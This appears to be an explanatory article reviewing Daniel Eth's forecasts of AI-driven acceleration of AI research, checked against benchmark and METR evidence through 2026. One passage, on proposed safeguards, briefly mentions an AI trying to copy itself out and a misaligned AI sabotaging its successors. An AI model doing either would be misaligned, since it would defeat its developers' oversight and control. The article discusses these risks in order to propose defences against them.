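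Davidson and Houlden include this in their model. Suppose software must double N times for the pace of progress to double. Making training runs twice as fast as well takes one more doubling of software, for a total of N + 1. The pace still keeps doubling, but each doubling needs 20% more software progress if N is 5, or 5% more if N is 20, as their median values imply.

This argument assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Eth and co-authors wrote in 2026 that it is unclear how far the workarounds can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit progress.

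### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the starting speed, the distance to the limits of software, the penalty for working in parallel, and r. Software alone produced more than three years of overall AI progress within one year in about 60% of them, and more than ten years of progress in about 20%. They measure a year of progress by the recent combined pace of hardware and software, so three years means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Adding retraining hardly changed the results. A version in which AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, partly because it started with a higher r and more room for improvement.

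One objection is that most of the inputs are guesses, and that readers may mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They warn of "garbage in, garbage out", call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that at most one significant figure deserves attention. Every simulation also assumes a σ of 1, which excludes the hard ceiling that appears if labour and compute are complements. Someone who thinks that ceiling is likely should lower the 60%.

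### The verdict and the proposals

Eth and Davidson's verdict was "at least decently likely", but they added that nobody could be confident either way. If an explosion happened, they thought AI software might soon be doubling every few days or faster. The historical data alone don't establish that r would be above 1. The case also depends on the upward adjustments for capability and on a fairly mild compute bottleneck.

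They propose that AI companies measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted third parties. They also propose that companies test whether a new system can automate AI research, before training it and before deploying it, and track how much existing AI tools help their staff.

The third proposal is for companies to commit not to build systems that push software progress past some threshold, such as five times the recent pace, until they have protections in place. These would include security strong enough to stop government hackers and an AI trying to copy itself out, safeguards against a misaligned AI sabotaging its successors, and outside approval for high-stakes decisions. Given Eth and Davidson's guess of a three- to sixfold initial speed-up, a company might reach the threshold almost as soon as it had ASARA, so the protections would have to be ready before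 then.

Eth and co-authors extended these ideas in 2026. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would also allow better estimates of r. They suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

The timing of a pause could matter a great deal. In April 2025, Eth remarked that the pause in AI 2027, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress published that month, worked only because of its timing. In the 2025 report's example with r = 3, a company that took 73 days after ASARA to agree on a pause would by then have software 32 times as good as at the start of that period.

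## Eth's dated claims checked against events through 2026

Eth's public forecasts rarely include both a number and a deadline. Eth does not appear to have published a median date for AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) or a bet on one. The clearest deadline comes from a 2013 paper, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, in which Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale examined whether a computer could run a working model of an entire human brain by 2063. They thought success was the most likely of the four futures they considered.

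| Date | Claim | What would count against it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The likeliest future includes whole brain emulation by 2063 | No emulation by then | Untested |
| August 2022 | The yearly chance of transformative AI should not dip between 2026 and 2030 | A good reason to expect slower progress in those years | Fair criticism, but untested as a forecast |
| March 2025 | AI progress will probably speed up before AI does all the research | A steady pace right up to ASARA | Borne out so far |
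| By April 2025 | More people will worry about AI risk once AI automates AI research | Sceptics who stay unmoved as automation spreads | Too vague |
| May 2025 | A halt in compute growth would slow progress about threefold | A much larger or smaller slowdown after a halt | Untested |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 was in line with earlier trends | A result far from the trend line | Borne out |
| August 2025 | Fast progress will continue | A marked slowdown | Borne out |
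| August 2025 | Exponentially growing inputs give smoothly exponential time horizons | A bend in time horizons with no bend in inputs | In doubt |

### GPT-5 and the models after it

The posts about GPT-5 are the easiest to score. On 8 August 2025, Eth invited readers to compare the model with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured the time horizons of both. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3.

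That is an increase of 49%, or one doubling every six and a half months. METR's long-run estimate was a doubling every seven months, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on the earlier trend, and Eth's claim about earlier trends was right on the best-known measure of the time. A doubling every three and a half months would have put GPT-5 at a little over three hours, so someone who already believed in that faster pace could have called it a disappointment.

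The old line then proved too low. Extended from GPT-5 to February 2026, it gives a time horizon of about 4 hours. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its task set in between, but even the bottom of the interval is above the line.

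In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that progress had quickly overtaken a guess made in January, that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. Cotra also warned that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the set's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

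METR later added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that measurement was becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

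The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Epoch AI's newsletter that month described as above the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

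Naam (2026) pressed this objection much harder in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could complete in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of task an AI could complete as an employee. It is weaker evidence against Eth's claim that the fast progress of recent years would continue, because the benchmarks that showed the earlier progress have continued to show it since.

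### Forecasters who moved the other way

Some prominent forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. Greenblatt's median was about the start of 2034, around two years later than it had been in January. In April, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had a median of 2031 for AI better than top human experts, and by November it was 2035.

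Greenblatt reasoned that for AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, at perhaps 25%. *METR Time Horizons*, a later LessWrong analysis of METR's updated figures, found that time horizons had doubled about every 107 days among models released since 2024. That is close to the required pace, but it applies to 50% reliability rather than 80%.

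Both forecasters changed direction in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt, who had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, wrote that it would be faster. Greenblatt had thought that time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but the ratio seemed to be around 20. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. That milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

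Eth's advice after GPT-5 has held up better than these revisions, but it was also much safer. "Fast AI progress" would have been right whether the rate of progress had stayed the same or doubled, while Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project gave dates and probabilities that could more easily prove wrong.

### Smooth growth and acceleration

Later in August 2025, Eth tried to explain why METR's time horizons had grown so steadily. The LessWrong linkpost *Exponential increase is the default* reproduces the thread. Eth proposed a power law between what goes into technological progress and what comes out, the same relationship that the 2025 report uses to define r. In symbols, if H is the time horizon and I is the amount of input,

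H = c × I^k,

where c and k are constants. If inputs grow by a factor g each year, time horizons grow by a factor g^k each year, which is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale.

Eth gave two reasons to expect inputs to grow exponentially. Chips get cheaper at a roughly steady exponential rate, and better AI creates hype, which attracts more researchers and investment. Eth conceded that the second reason was fuzzier, since hype could also produce growth that isn't exponential. (A prediction at the end of the linkpost, that AI will master messier tasks along the same curve, comes from the person who reposted the thread.)

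Under the power law, if k stays the same, inputs must grow much faster for time horizons to double twice as often. A doubling every seven months multiplies time horizons by about 3.3 a year, and a doubling every three and a half months multiplies them by about 11, which is 3.3 squared. The yearly growth factor of the inputs must also be squared, so inputs that had been growing fourfold a year would have to start growing sixteenfold.

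There is little sign that inputs jumped like that in 2024, when the faster trend began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, a new technique changed the trend. Eth's power law can accommodate that by changing c or k, but if the constants change whenever the trend does, the law predicts little. Growth still looks roughly exponential both before and after the change, so the claim is in doubt rather than simply wrong.

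In March 2025, Eth and Davidson thought that AI progress would probably speed up before AI could do all the research. The best evidence so far of such a speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews, and concluded that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

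Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%, since 80% of the 90% increase is 72%.

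*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The 80% figure is much less certain, and outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought other causes had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Smaller pieces of evidence point in the same direction. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from using the newer model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI's multiplier on their coding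 productivity had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the rise is more informative than the level, but it could also mislead if staff became more enthusiastic about AI over the same period.

None of this amounts to ASARA. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. At least at one company and on tasks with clear answers, the speed-up has therefore come before full automation, as Eth and Davidson expected.

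This success makes the August thread even harder to defend. The power law could still hold if AI's own work counts as an input. But each better model adds more research labour than the last, so inputs and time horizons would both grow faster than exponentially, as they do in the 2025 report's model when r is above 1. The forecast of smooth exponential growth would then fail for the same reason that the forecast of a speed-up succeeded. The two forecasts are compatible only if the smooth-growth forecast describes a period when people do nearly all the research, and by late 2026 that period seems to be ending at the leading companies.

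### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which showed a sharper acceleration. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

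In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed an explanation for this that does not require AI to have begun speeding up AI research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use a stock of computing power that had grown in the meantime. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw argued that other explanations should have to be better than this one, but did not claim that it was complete.

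The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no such break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This might explain why loss broke from its trend and the indexes did not. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The loss record adds some support to the March forecast, but much less than the factor of seven suggests. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because it tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

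### If compute stopped growing

In May 2025, Eth argued against "2030 or bust", the idea that if AI does not become transformative by about 2030, slower growth in compute will put it off for a long time. Eth's threefold slowdown follows from Epoch AI's estimate that compute counts for two parts of progress and algorithms for one:

(2 + 1) / 1 = 3.

Without growth in compute, progress would be three times slower, so five years' worth at the old pace would take fifteen. Eth thought this slowdown was substantial, but not enough to call a "bust". If compute growth only halved, progress would continue at two-thirds of the old pace.

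Compute has kept growing, so nobody has been able to test this. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in February 2026, and compute grows fourfold a year, then software accounts for more than 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Stopping compute growth would then slow progress by a factor of only about 1.6.

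Both calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving as before. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a company short of compute may also struggle to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link by having investment in compute also drive algorithmic progress. Time horizons then grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute stopped growing, they would too. The model assumes that there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't show that Eth is wrong, but it does show how much the qualifier "naively" in his post matters.

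### The dip in Cotra's timeline

The comment about a "dip between 2026 and 2030" concerns Cotra's August 2022 timeline, which Stein-Perlman (2022) shared on August 3 in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra had mentioned a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026, along with 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The chance therefore grows by almost 3 percentage points a year until the start of 2026, 1.25 a year from then to 2030, and 3.3 a year from 2030 to 2036. Cotra had given no reason for the yearly chance to fall and then rise again.

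Cotra mostly accepted the point about 2026, saying in the comments that the 10% looked a bit high and that it was tempting to move it to 2027 or 2028. Moving it to 2028 would remove the dip, as would Eth's suggestion of 5% by 2026. The yearly chance would then be just under 2 percentage points until 2028 and 2.5 from then until 2030. Cotra still defended a high yearly chance followed by a lower one, arguing that spending on training was growing very fast from a low base and could not keep doing so forever, so the years of rapid growth should carry more of the probability.

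Events so far provide almost no evidence about whether Cotra or Eth was right. Transformative AI had not arrived by the start of 2026. Cotra's figures gave that outcome a 90% probability and Eth's suggested curve gave it 95%, which favours Eth's number by a ratio of only 1.06. But the pace of progress in 2026 makes a quiet period before 2030 less plausible, and Cotra's forecasts that year also leaned against one.

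### Whether automated research worries more people

In a LessWrong comment written by April 2025, Daniel_Eth disagreed with someone who thought that tests of automated AI research worry only people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Eth argued that most people who dismiss the danger do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound less like science fiction once AI was visibly doing AI research.

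By November 2026 the condition had been at least partly met, and the news did alarm people. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding to a general audience. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, said the study had sparked fears of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people.

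But Eth's claim was about people who had not been worried before, and the coverage does not show who became afraid. Kaplan wrote in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he co-founded Anthropic, which has warned about AI risk for years, so he is not an example of someone newly worried. Other AI news from the same months could also have frightened people. A proper test would be to survey the same people before and after they learned that AI was speeding up AI research, and ask those who changed their minds why. Eth would also have to say how many people count as "a lot".
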